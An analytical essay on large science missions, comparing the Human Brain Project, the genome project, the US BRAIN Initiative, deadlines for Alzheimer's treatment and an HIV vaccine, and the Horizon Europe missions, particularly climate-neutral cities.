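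On 7 July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, which later gathered more than 800 signatures. They said the project was too narrow and badly governed, and asked for a transparent review of its science and management before the Commission renewed its funding. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported that they also wanted the Commission to name the reviewers. If the Commission could not provide such a review, they wanted the money, around €100 million a year from the EU and national governments, to go to grants for neuroscientists' own proposals. If it refused that too, they would boycott the partnering projects, which national funders were supposed to pay for.

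The signatories had an obvious interest in more funding for individual grants, but many of them could also have applied for the project's money, which they were offering to give up.

The project's leaders replied that the letter "divides, rather than unifies" efforts to understand the brain, and invited the signatories to talk, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. Robert Madelin, the Commission official responsible, was "pretty confident" that many of the concerns would be resolved within a couple of months, but the dispute lasted much longer. That autumn the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. In March 2015, with two members dissenting, the committee sided with the critics on almost every point.

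The mediators found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and that several board members had awarded funds to their own projects. Markram also belonged to every board that was supposed to advise him. The Conversation's *After years of conflict, huge project could help scientists decipher the brain* (2015) quotes the mediators as calling the project "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about benefits to health. They wanted fewer priorities, concrete objectives that the project could reach in the time available, the return of cognitive neuroscience, money for outside groups, and an honest public account of the project's purpose. They supported its work on databases and software.

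The Commission's own reviewers also reported that month. Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* emphasised their demand for "important corrective actions". In slides for its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) called the same review positive. Both descriptions may be fair, because without an agreed measure of progress a reviewer can praise a year's work and still doubt the project's direction.

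### From simulation to infrastructure

The board had voted in February 2015 to abolish the three-person executive committee, and a board of 22 replaced it. Scientific leadership later moved from Lausanne to Jülich. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and turned towards brain imaging, atlases and simpler models that treat large groups of neurons as a single unit. Its main product became EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data and run simulations. Frégnac reports that by the end the consortium itself thought nobody could build a complete digital copy of the brain, and doubted that one would be much use.

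Funding also fell short. The project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but according to the project's brochure, the figure includes partners' contributions. National governments were supposed to provide close to half of the planned €1 billion, but Research Professional News reported in 2015 that their agencies were reluctant to join, while EU funding was shrinking and the project's scientific goals were widening. When the project closed in September 2023, the future of EBRAINS was still in doubt. The Commission had rejected an application for €38 million that March, but granted that amount in January 2024 to continue developing the service until 2026.

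Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts writing for the Commission, assessed the project very favourably. They pointed to more than 3,000 publications and an atlas with maps of over 200 brain areas. They also praised computer models of individual patients' brains, which might help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. A trial at 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people to test whether the models do help. The project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. These figures are good evidence that researchers wanted the service, but much weaker evidence that anyone understands the brain better. The panel accepts that nobody understands it fully.

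Frégnac finds the results disappointing for the money, although he respects much of the individual work. He complains that the project kept revising its objectives while the Commission kept changing the reviewers, so nobody tracked the whole project by a consistent standard. Fred Wolf, a German theorist who left after signing the open letter, expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and saw none. The two men and the panel disagree more about the project's purpose than about what it produced. Neither side is neutral, since Wolf and Frégnac were early critics and the panel worked for the funder.

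### A unit of progress

A unit of progress is something that everyone working on a mission can count in the same way, with each addition bringing the goal closer. DNA letters fit this definition very well, because a letter sequenced in Missouri counted the same as one sequenced in Cambridge, and a third laboratory could check either by sequencing the DNA again. A billion letters was a third of the way to the goal. Funders could also compare prices, and in 1999 NIH concentrated most of its sequencing money in three large centres. Small laboratories had feared roughly this outcome, but NIH could at least show how much sequence its money bought.

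Neurons are not an equivalent unit for the brain, because a simulated neuron can be anything from a couple of equations to a detailed model of every branch and chemical channel, and neuroscientists don't agree on how much detail matters. Frégnac notes that after ten years they still did not know whether the electrical spikes that neurons send are enough for a useful simulation. The project did map part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. That is about 1/17,000 of the brain's neurons, but the fraction doesn't measure how much of its task the project had completed, because a map of the cells doesn't show whether a model built from it will behave like a hippocampus.

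The genome project also had a method that worked on a small scale. Its laboratories finished sequencing the genomes of yeast (12 million letters) in 1996 and a worm (nearly 100 million) in 1998, before they read most of the human sequence. The project therefore came close to meeting Sarewitz and Nelson's rule about improving an existing technical core. Markram's group did not publish a full account of its simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons until October 2015, two years after the Human Brain Project began. Even then, critics doubted that copying the circuitry would explain how the brain works.

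When a project has a good unit of progress, people can overlook the gap between what it measures and what they want from it. At the White House in 2000, President Clinton said the genome would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, if not all. Nobody could have promised that by 2003, and the genome project's managers met their deadline partly because they had promised only the sequence. The Human Brain Project could also have chosen a modest goal, such as an atlas of a stated number of brain areas at a stated resolution, but it might then have lost the competition for funding. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that it would have won without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

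Critics also influenced the genome project earlier than they influenced the brain project. The genome project's sceptics helped rewrite its plan two years before Congress set a completion date. Most of the brain project's sceptics left or lost their funding, and its leadership accepted their main points only after a public revolt, more than a year into the ten-year project.

### Is the brain simply harder?

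The genome project probably succeeded in large part because reading DNA is easier than simulating a brain. Researchers can read a gene without knowing what it does, but a simulation is only as good as its builders' knowledge of how the parts work. Biologists had mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a small worm by 1986, but when the Human Brain Project began in 2013, nobody could reproduce the animal's full behaviour from that map. Reforming its executive committee would not have enabled the project to simulate a human brain by 2023.

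The graphene project gives some support to this view. It was chosen in the same competition, by the same secret jury, and was promised the same sum, but it caused no revolt. According to its final report, cited by Frégnac, it delivered 60–70% of the specific applications it had promised. The Commission's selection process evidently didn't ruin every flagship. But graphene was a known material, and finding uses for it was largely an engineering problem.

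Difficulty alone is a weaker explanation for the American BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013. Neuroscientists made similar complaints about its vague goals and about money taken from other work. The National Institute of Mental Health put it on hold, and a panel of 15 brain experts spent a year redefining it, partly through public workshops. The panel decided to develop better tools for recording and stimulating neurons, and to let many teams compete for grants. The American and European projects faced the same limited understanding of the brain, but engineers can measure progress on tools, for example by how many neurons a device records at once.

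By 2015 the US BRAIN Initiative was in much better shape than the Human Brain Project, according to Scientific American. That was an early verdict, and failure is harder to see in a programme that builds tools than in one that promises to simulate a brain. The comparison suggests that the state of neuroscience made some goals feasible and ruled out others, though it doesn't prove that better management would have rescued Markram's plan. A jury with more neuroscientists might have been able to tell the European Commission which goals were feasible.

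## Public deadlines: Alzheimer's disease by 2025 and an HIV vaccine by 2007

The managers of the Human Genome Project could set a realistic date because they knew roughly how fast laboratories read DNA. Nobody had a comparable measure for Alzheimer's disease or an HIV vaccine, but American officials set dates for both. In 1997 President Clinton called for an HIV vaccine within ten years. In 2012 the Obama administration adopted the goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025. There is still no HIV vaccine, and by 2025 doctors could offer some Alzheimer's patients two drugs that slow the disease slightly.

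### Forecasts, targets and commitments

Suppose a health minister says that her country will have a new tuberculosis vaccine by 2036. She may be making a forecast, stating what she expects to happen. A forecast implies a probability, even if unstated, and a minister who privately puts the chance at 40% shouldn't be surprised to miss the date. She may instead be setting a target, a result she wants people to work towards, perhaps sooner than she expects it. Or she may be making a commitment to do something within her control, such as paying for four trials by 2030, which she can do whether or not the vaccine works.

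A public deadline helps people who depend on one another coordinate. A company won't build a vaccine factory years before anyone needs it, and a hospital won't train trial staff too early, so both need to know when to be ready. A minister can also use the date to estimate what finishing on time would cost, which helps her ask for money. The deadline also forces officials to choose among projects. If it is 2036, for example, they can drop any project that could not deliver by then.

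This pressure to choose between projects can also do harm. A vaccine already in trials fits the timetable better than a study of how the bacterium lies dormant, even if the study would eventually lead to a better vaccine. As the date approaches, officials may be tempted to accept a weaker result as success. If they miss the deadline, the public may not believe the next one.

### The 2025 goal

The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, and its lobbying affiliate worked with Congress on the National Alzheimer's Project Act, which President Obama signed on 4 January 2011. The Act required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write a national plan, but it set no date for a treatment. The 2025 date appeared a year later in a draft of the plan, which gave no details of how to pay for the research (Neergaard 2012, *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025*).

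HHS's final *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*, released in May 2012, describes the goal in several ways. The heading is "Prevent and Effectively Treat Alzheimer's Disease by 2025". The text below it refers to developing ways to prevent and treat the disease by then, which is an easier goal, and also mentions delaying its progression. Another passage refers to "minimizing Alzheimer's disease as a health burden", which would mean getting treatments to millions of people. HHS gave no figure for how much a treatment had to help. It also warned that progress on long-range goals would depend on resources and scientific advances, a condition missing from the heading.

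The administration committed little money relative to its 2025 target. It found $50 million for research in 2012 and asked for another $80 million for 2013. HHS also promised interim milestones, and the 2013 update added a timeline, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *HHS releases 2013 update to the National Alzheimer's Plan* (2013).

The date was more useful for raising money. In 2014 Congress told NIH to estimate each year what it would cost to reach the 2025 goal, and to send the estimate directly to the president and Congress. NIH's annual spending on the disease rose from about $450 million in 2011 to about $3.8 billion in 2024, although the later figure also covers related dementias. The date gave lobbyists a yearly budget request to cite, though they might have won much of the increase without it, because the population was ageing and the cost of care was rising.

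### Drugs that could arrive in time

Drug trials take up most of the thirteen years that HHS allowed. Lecanemab, one of the two drugs that met the deadline, entered a mid-stage trial in December 2012 and received full US approval in July 2023. A drug for 2025 therefore had to be almost ready for trials in patients when HHS set the goal, and most of the leading candidates at that stage targeted amyloid.

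Amyloid is a protein fragment that forms clumps, called plaques, in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Many researchers think it starts the disease. Their best evidence is genetic. Rare mutations that increase the production of harmful amyloid cause dementia in middle age, and people with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, often develop dementia in their fifties. The evidence from drug trials was much weaker. CNN's *Alzheimer's Disease Fast Facts* (2026) lists two drugs that failed soon after the plan: solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid, in 2016, and verubecestat, a pill that reduces amyloid production, in 2017. More than 99% of experimental Alzheimer's drugs failed in trials between 2000 and 2020, according to HealthStat.gr's *Το Αλτσχάιμερ δεν θεωρείται πλέον νόσος χωρίς θεραπευτικές επιλογές*, a Greek summary of the World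 Alzheimer Report 2026.

Alzheimer's research began concentrating on amyloid in the 1990s, before the 2025 deadline was set, so the deadline can't have caused that focus. It may have prolonged the focus by making less developed ideas seem unlikely to be ready in time, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Aducanumab, another antibody against amyloid, shows how the definition of success can loosen. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail, then argued from fuller data that one had worked. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration approved the drug because it cleared plaques, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients unconvincing. Three of the advisers resigned, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. There is no evidence that the 2025 goal influenced the regulator, but the goal didn't define effective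 treatment, so it couldn't guard against a looser definition of success.

Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that clear amyloid, did better in large trials in people with early Alzheimer's. The scale in the table runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score means worse memory and daily functioning.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
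| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

Assuming patients decline at a steady rate, each drug delayed the disease's progression by about five months over the trial. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but some patients have died. In the donanemab trial, investigators attributed three deaths to the drug.

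Critics point out that doctors usually don't notice a change in a patient until it reaches one or two points on this scale. Supporters reply that this threshold applies to individuals, whereas the trials measured an average difference between groups, and that the difference may grow with longer treatment. Longer randomised trials could show whether it does, but they would be hard to run now that patients can get the drugs outside a trial. Even enthusiastic coverage, such as Cassella's (2026) *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*, reports only that the drugs "modestly slow decline" in the early stages.

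If delaying the disease was enough, the treatment half of the goal was met for some patients. No drug has been shown to prevent Alzheimer's, so the prevention half was not met.

In September 2024 the House debated a bill to extend the project through 2035, according to the Congressional Record (2024), and it became law in October. The law continues the planning for another decade but doesn't set a new date for a cure. It also emphasises healthy ageing and risk reduction, to match a sixth goal that HHS had already added, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *NAPA Reauthorization Act*. In October 2026 HHS updated the plan again and put prevention first, as Walters (2026) reported in *HHS Updates National Alzheimer Disease Plan to Prioritize Prevention*. Prevention may well be the better approach, but it is much harder to judge by a fixed date because it can take decades to know whether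 it worked.

### A vaccine in two years, then in ten

The first date for an HIV vaccine was a forecast. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. In the text of her statement, she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years" (McGinnis and Heckler, 1984, *Statement by Secretary Heckler*). *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper from the same day, says more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for testing within that time.

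People later remembered Heckler as having promised a finished vaccine. According to The Spokesman-Review, she came to regard "promising a vaccine" as a serious miscalculation. In an interview quoted by National History Day, a student history contest, she says that the two-year estimate came from Robert Gallo, the government virologist whose team had isolated the virus, and that it was "totally incorrect". The estimate was nearly right about testing, which turned out to be much easier than making a vaccine that worked. The world's first trial of an HIV vaccine took place in Zaire in 1986, and the first American trial began in 1988 (Esparza, 2013, *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?*).

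Most successful vaccines imitate the immunity that people acquire by recovering from an infection. People almost never recover from HIV unaided, so researchers had no such immunity to copy. The virus also mutates so fast that antibodies against one strain often don't work against another.

Campaigners asked for the HIV vaccine deadline. AVAC (2001), the AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition, says that in 1996 it was the first organisation to demand that the United States make a vaccine a national goal. In *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland*, Clinton (1997) recalled Kennedy's Moon landing and presented the target as a commitment, asking Americans to "commit ourselves to developing an AIDS vaccine within the next decade". He added that there were "no guarantees", then said that the only question was when.

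Clinton's actual commitment was a new vaccine research centre at NIH. It would combine parts of two existing institutes and have no separate funds, according to the Pink Sheet's *AIDS Vaccine Research Center to Be Formed at NIH, Clinton Announces*. The speech may have helped the centre get money later, since a recollection in the Clinton Foundation's *The Golden Years in Medical Research* credits it with persuading Congress to invest. *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997) reported in July that even the head of the American vaccine effort thought the timetable optimistic.

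AVAC used the date to hold the government to account and reported on progress each year. Its first assessment, as summarised on AVAC's *About Us* page, was that the world would miss the 2007 deadline. It blamed excessive caution, unclear responsibility and low investment by drug companies. In 2004, AVAC stopped counting down to the deadline.

### STEP, RV144 and Mosaico

The first two large HIV vaccine trials, which tested a protein from the surface of the virus, failed in 2003. Researchers then turned from antibodies to killer T cells, which destroy infected cells. The STEP trial began in 2004 with 3,000 people in the Americas, the Caribbean and Australia. Its vaccine used a disabled cold virus to carry three HIV genes into the body. Among people with little existing immunity to the cold virus, a planned review in September 2007 found 24 infections in the vaccine group and 21 in the placebo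 group. Some men outside this low-immunity population seemed more likely to catch HIV after vaccination. The organisers stopped the trial four months after Clinton's deadline.

RV144, a trial of 16,402 adults in Thailand, tested a vaccine that combined a bird virus carrying HIV genes with a surface protein like the one that had failed in 2003. In 2004, 22 scientists publicly opposed going ahead with the trial. But in 2009 the organisers reported 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 31.2%. If the vaccine had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 25. Two other analyses of the trial gave weaker results. A modified version of the vaccine later failed in a South African trial, which researchers stopped in 2020.

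The Mosaico trial started in 2019 with about 3,900 men and transgender people in Europe and the Americas. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine combined genetic sequences from many strains so that the immune system would recognise more of them. In January 2023 the trial's monitors found that the vaccine gave no protection, and the organisers ended the trial. No HIV vaccine has yet reached the market, at least sixteen years after Clinton's 2007 deadline.

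### Drugs without a deadline

Treatment did much better. From the mid-1990s, combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from copying itself, made the infection manageable. AIDS killed 547,000 people in 2025, the fewest in 30 years, according to NPR's *Amid U.S. funding cuts, the International AIDS Conference faces an uncertain future* (2026). These drugs can also prevent infection, and one trial of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, recorded no infections among the women who received it. Wes Sundquist, whose discoveries led to lenacapavir, credits "patient, persistent basic science" in Think Global Health's *NIH Budget Cuts Threaten HIV Research*.

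In 1997 Clinton said that only a vaccine could limit and eventually eliminate the threat of AIDS. American agencies funded both vaccine research and the drugs that have since saved millions of lives. A funder who took Clinton literally would have underfunded the drugs. About 1.2 million people still acquired HIV in 2025, so the case for a vaccine remains strong.

### What missing the date cost

Spending on HIV vaccine research grew from $186 million in 1997 to $841 million in 2016, according to AVAC's *Financing the Search* (2017). Most of the growth came before the deadline, and spending had reached $933 million by 2006 (AVAC, 2007). In 2008 it fell by 10%, the first drop since records began in 2000. In *Adapting to Realities*, Feuer, Fisher and colleagues (2009) attribute more than half of the fall to lower spending by companies and suggest the failed trials and the economic downturn as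 possible causes, but they don't mention the missed deadline. Because the STEP trial failed in the same year as the deadline, the spending totals can't separate the effects of the two, and no study appears to have tried to do so.

Most researchers seem to have stayed in the field. Esparza, who worked on the global vaccine effort for more than 25 years, complains that many had built their careers on HIV and had little reason to "kill early and kill hard" when an approach looked weak. Young scientists thought the field too crowded to enter. According to AVAC, the share of NIH's vaccine money that went to individual investigators roughly halved between 1998 and 2005, as NIH moved towards large consortia. This probably mattered more to young immunologists than the 1997 speech that set the deadline, though nobody has counted how many left or why.

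The serious cuts came much later, in May 2025, when NIH officials told two research consortia that the agency would not renew their funding, which had totaled $258 million over seven years. The government had chosen "to go with currently available approaches", according to CBS News' *Trump administration ending multiple HIV vaccine studies, scientists and officials say*. The success of existing drugs had thus become a reason not to fund vaccine research. Officials also complained of duplication, but CBS doesn't report that they cited the missed date. NDTV Profit's *HIV, TB Vaccine Research In Limbo As Trump Administration Delays Funding Renewals* reported that in October 2026 a delay in renewing grants also put the main network for HIV vaccine trials in doubt.

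The evidence on public trust is anecdotal. AVAC admitted in 2007 that a vaccine had been described as "5 to 10 years" away for about that long, and warned that anything less than honesty would damage the field's credibility. Gloomy articles appeared the following year, but AVAC (2008) links most of them to an NIH meeting held after STEP failed. No one seems to have asked the public the same survey question before and after either deadline. Congress renewed the Alzheimer's project unanimously, so missing the full goal has not obviously reduced its political support. Cancer research also survived its missed dates of 1976 and 2015. Officials may have learned that an over-optimistic date brings in money and carries little penalty.

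### Dates for dropping a route

*A Strategy for Developing an HIV Vaccine* (2005), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, criticised a new global plan for HIV vaccines because it had no timeline. The editorial accepted that nobody knew whether a vaccine was possible or could predict the necessary discoveries. But it still called for dates for evaluating specific goals, since otherwise nobody could say what had failed. A funder can meet such a date even when the science goes badly, because it only has to evaluate the goal and act on the result.

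The STEP trial shows how useful a review can be. Clinton's deadline passed in May 2007 without ending any line of research. That September, the trial's review stopped STEP and a sister trial in South Africa, and NIH moved money towards basic research. According to Esparza, the field had pursued one idea at a time, and funders had given little to the alternatives. He wanted them to reserve perhaps 10% of their total funding for unfashionable approaches, so that researchers would have other options when a favoured approach failed.

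Interim tests can also end work on a good idea. Lecanemab missed its main goal after 12 months of its mid-stage trial, and only the 18-month results persuaded its makers to continue. The Thai vaccine might also have failed in a smaller trial. STEP's review was based on 45 infections. With that many, a vaccine with 31% efficacy would on average result in about 18 infections in the vaccine group and 27 in the placebo group, and a useless vaccine would produce a gap at least that large by chance nearly one time in four.

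The right test therefore depends on how effective the product has to be. If the tuberculosis ministry needs a vaccine that prevents at least half of cases, it can run a fairly small trial, drop any candidate that falls clearly short, and accept that it will sometimes discard a weaker vaccine. If preventing 30% of cases would be enough, it must pay for larger trials and wait longer before deciding. It should publish the threshold before the results come in, when nobody knows which projects it will end.

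## The Horizon Europe missions

The European Commission launched five missions in September 2021 as part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. They concern cancer, adaptation to climate change, oceans and fresh waters, climate-neutral cities, and soil, and all have a public deadline of 2030. The missions grew out of Mazzucato's 2018 report, so they are a fairly direct test of her framework.

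The Commission's office in Romania announced that the adaptation and cities missions had already met their 2030 objectives, according to Mediafax's *Misiunile Comisiei Europene din 5 domenii cheie pentru sănătatea mediului*. Yet as of November 2024, the Commission had not recognised any city as climate-neutral. Both statements can be true because the announcement counted cities that had written plans.

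### Five goals

The latest counts in the table come from a European Commission statement reported in The Brussels Times article *EU climate resilience targets surpassed as Horizon Missions eye 2030 ambitions*. The spending total comes from the Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026).

| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Latest count |
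|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Improve the lives of more than 3 million people | Current projects expected to improve 2.3 million lives by 2030 |
| Adaptation to climate change | Support at least 150 regions and communities to become resilient | 292 regional and local authorities have carried out adaptation measures |
| Ocean and waters | Restore Europe's seas and fresh waters | 121 solutions tested at 349 sites |
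| Cities | 100 climate-neutral and smart cities | 107 cities have signed climate city contracts |
| Soil | 100 living labs and lighthouses | 45 living labs |
| Budget for all five | | 321 grants worth €2.48 billion, 2021–25 |

The soil mission aims to set up 100 living labs and lighthouses, and it is the only mission whose goal the Commission can reach just by funding enough projects. A living lab is a group of farmers, scientists and companies that tests methods on working land, and a lighthouse is a site that does this especially well. The Commission could set up all 100 while Europe's soils continued to deteriorate. It already tracks soil health with 19 indicators on a public dashboard, so it could have set a target for soil health itself.

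The ocean mission took numerical targets from existing EU strategies, including one to halve plastic litter at sea. That target is less ambitious than the 90% cut in Mazzucato's example, but it is measurable. The number of test sites rose from 225 at the end of 2024 to 349, but this doesn't measure the reduction in litter.

The cancer mission has a target for how many people's lives it should improve, but no agreed definition of an improved life. In the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), officials acknowledged that this was hard to define because cancer can return after treatment. At that point the mission was supporting 20 clinical trials with just over 3,000 patients, about a thousandth of the people it hopes to help. It had also paid for a travelling exhibition on prevention and screening, which drew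 16,804 visitors in Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Most of the 2.3 million people projected to benefit must therefore do so in other ways, perhaps through better screening. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell how much a person's life must improve to count towards the target.

The Commission has published several totals for the adaptation mission, which measure different things. In April 2026 the mission's board counted 333 regions and local authorities that had received support (European Commission, *Mission Board reflection paper highlights progress and calls for sustained support*, 2026). A month later, the European Commission's *EU Mission on Adaptation to Climate Change publishes its 2025/26 Activity Report* (2026) put participation at more than 400. The figure of 292 is the most informative because it covers authorities that have acted, but even these are not necessarily resilient.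 The Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, for example, used one mission project to exchange information with other regions, raise awareness among local politicians and explore improvements to its water network. Severe floods hit the region in 2023, and its residents would presumably judge the mission by how much damage the next flood does.

### Who is in charge

In spring 2019 the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed on a draft of the Horizon Europe law, which named five broad mission areas. The Commission then appointed a board of outside experts for each area. It published their names, which it had not done for the jury that chose the Human Brain Project. The boards proposed specific missions in 2020, and the Commission revised and adopted them in 2021. The boards now advise on carrying out the missions.

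A senior Commission official manages each mission with the help of a secretariat. The Commission allocates most of the money through work programmes, which list the topics it will fund and the budget for each. National governments vote on these programmes in a committee. Universities, companies and public authorities then compete for grants, and outside experts score their proposals. A mission manager can influence the next set of topics but can't simply close a weak project and give its money to a stronger one, as General Groves could during the Manhattan Project.

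National governments control much of what the missions need, including hospitals, building rules and energy taxes. In January 2024 an expert group that monitors the missions for the Commission reported that most countries were still at an early stage. Governments had moved faster where a mission matched a strategy they already had, or arrived while they were revising their plans. This pattern is encouraging for cooperation but makes the missions' own effect harder to identify, because some of these governments would have acted anyway.

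The missions also compete for attention with the rest of the programme. Horizon Europe organises its collaborative research into six subject clusters, 60 partnerships with industry and governments, and the five missions. According to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* (2025), the main work programme was more than 3,000 pages long.

All the mission money comes out of the budget for this collaborative research. By the end of 2025 the missions had received about 8% of the grants awarded from it. Across Horizon Europe, around 70% of proposals that passed the quality threshold got no funding, and the Commission would have needed another €118.5 billion to fund them all. Ending the missions would have covered only about 2% of that shortfall, though some good projects presumably went unfunded because of them.

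### From selection to label

In 2022 the Commission selected 112 of the 377 cities that had expressed interest in the cities mission. A hundred are in the EU, with at least one in every member state, and 12, including Oslo and Istanbul, are in associated countries. The 100 EU cities have only about 12% of the EU's population, so much of the mission's value depends on other cities copying them. The Council of the EU likewise expects the mission to help countries meet their climate targets partly by spreading practical knowledge.

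Each city then writes a climate city contract with local companies, residents and other public bodies. The contract contains commitments, an action plan and a plan to fund it. It is not legally binding. If the Commission assesses the contract favourably, the city receives the EU mission label.

Suppose a city wants to stop heating its homes with gas. Under its action plan, the city might extend the district heating network in the dense centre and install heat pumps in the suburbs. The investment plan would estimate the cost and divide it between the city, the heating company, homeowners and lenders. In the commitments, the heating company might promise to lay the pipes and a university to train installers. Writing this down could expose a conflict early, for example if the company had assumed in its own investment plan that homes would use gas until 2040. But the mayor can't force the company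 to lay the pipes, and the next mayor might not support the plan.

The approach fits Mazzucato's criterion of multiple, bottom-up solutions, because each city chooses its own route. It is less clear how much research it involves. Heat pumps, insulation and trams already exist, and many cities mainly need to find out how to pay for them, get permission for them and persuade people to use them. Testing ways to do this in a hundred cities is useful, provided someone records which methods fail.

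By October 2024, 53 cities had the label. A year later, another 11, including Munich, Rome and Amsterdam, brought the total to 103, according to the European Commission's *EU Cities Mission marks milestone* (2025). Those 11 had taken about three and a half years after selection to get their plans approved, and had just over five years left to carry them out.

### What counts as climate-neutral

Cities use a definition of climate neutrality from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. A city adds up the greenhouse gases released within its boundaries, mainly by buildings, traffic, industry and waste. It also counts emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys from outside, and from treating its waste elsewhere. It leaves out most emissions from making the food, clothes and cement its residents import.

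A city may offset up to 20% of its initial emissions instead of cutting them, for example by planting trees or paying for removals elsewhere. A city that started with a million tonnes a year could therefore still emit 200,000 tonnes in 2030 and qualify as climate-neutral, if it offset all of them.

The Commission projects that the cities' plans will cut emissions by 76% by 2030. A cut of that size would leave the same city emitting 240,000 tonnes, 40,000 more than the definition allows it to offset. If the Commission calculated its projection on the same basis, the plans taken together would fall slightly short of neutrality even if every city carried them out in full. The 76% is an average, so some cities may plan larger cuts and others smaller ones.

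The projected 76% cut is also very fast. A city whose emissions were still at their starting level at the end of 2025 would have to reduce them by about a quarter every year to achieve it by the end of 2030. Cities that have already made progress could go more slowly. But delays can add emissions for years, because a gas boiler installed in 2026 may well still be running in 2035.

### Research money and investment

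The Commission set aside €360 million from Horizon Europe for the cities mission in 2022 and 2023. Shared equally among 112 cities, that would be about €3.2 million each. A city could use this to hire engineers or test a new heating scheme in one district, but not to rebuild its energy system.

In a city with 200,000 homes that need better insulation and new heating, the work would cost about €6 billion at an assumed €30,000 per home, not counting buses, power lines or public buildings. The €3.2 million would pay for about 100 homes.

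The mission is supposed to attract the rest of the money. Cities with the label can get financial advice and introductions to investors from a Climate City Capital Hub. They can also apply for loans from a €2 billion fund at the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, according to e-mc2's *EU Cities Mission marks milestone*. The fund amounts to less than €20 million per city.

The Commission now reports more than €13 billion of "supported or developing investment" behind the contracts. This much larger sum comes to about €120 million per city, which would still upgrade only 4,000 of the 200,000 homes in the example. The total includes projects still in development, some of which may never be built. Some of the investment would also have happened without the mission. The EU planned €24 billion for sustainable urban development between 2021 and 2027 through its regional funds (The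 Brussels Times, *EU funds €62m for smarter urban solutions amid report on city growth*), and cities outside the mission can use that money too.

In June 2026 NetZeroCities, the project that helps cities prepare their contracts, held a conference for cities with national and EU officials. Its *EU Cities Mission Conference 2026 Action Brief* (2026) called for national governments, regions and EU institutions to become "active enablers", so that cities could turn their contracts into real investment. The call is significant because NetZeroCities has an interest in promoting the contracts. A national government sets taxes on gas and electricity, and often decides how much a city may borrow. If gas stays cheap, a homeowner has little reason to buy a heat pump, however good the city's plan is.

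### Where the cities stand now

At the latest count, 107 of the 112 cities had signed contracts. The Commission has not reported how far emissions in these cities have fallen since 2022, and the 76% is a projection from plans. As of November 2024, the date of the most recent official statement on the subject, no city had become climate-neutral.

The Commission has also changed how it describes the goal. The mission's full name is "100 Climate-Neutral and Smart Cities by 2030". When the hundredth city received its label in October 2025, the Commission announced that it had passed its target of "supporting 100 cities in their plans" to become climate-neutral. Supporting plans is much easier than achieving neutrality and far more within the Commission's control. It would be an acceptable milestone, but the Commission presented it as the mission's target.

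A fair evaluation in 2030 would need a comparison group, because emissions are falling in many European cities as power stations burn less coal. The 265 cities that expressed interest in 2022 but weren't selected would be a natural choice because their mayors also wanted to take part, which makes any difference in emissions less likely to reflect enthusiasm alone. The selected cities were probably better prepared, which would exaggerate the mission's effect unless evaluators adjusted for it. The unselected cities would also have to measure their emissions in the same way as the selected ones, and someone would have to pay them to do so.

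### Reviews from 2023 to 2026

The Commission published its first review of the missions in July 2023. It had good reason to want a positive result, because the Horizon Europe law limited missions to 10% of the collaborative research budget for the first three years and allowed a larger share only after a favourable assessment. Its staff examined each mission separately and consulted people involved, many of whom described the governance as "cumbersome, complex and lacking transparency". The Commission kept all five missions and promised to simplify their governance with member states, involve more private companies and help local authorities publicise the work. Over the next two years it strengthened central coordination, organised exchanges between countries and rewrote the boards' terms of reference.

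In 2024 an outside expert group chaired by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, called for larger changes in *Align, Act, Accelerate*, its review of the whole of Horizon Europe. According to the European Commission, the group suggested placing missions under "a suitable level of political ownership" and using the research programme to pay only for their research and innovation. For the cities mission, this might mean that ministers for housing, transport and energy would take charge and pay for most of the work. They have larger budgets than a research department and can change the rules that hold cities back. But they might lose interest in a mission they hadn't started, and research budgets would be too small to keep it going without them.

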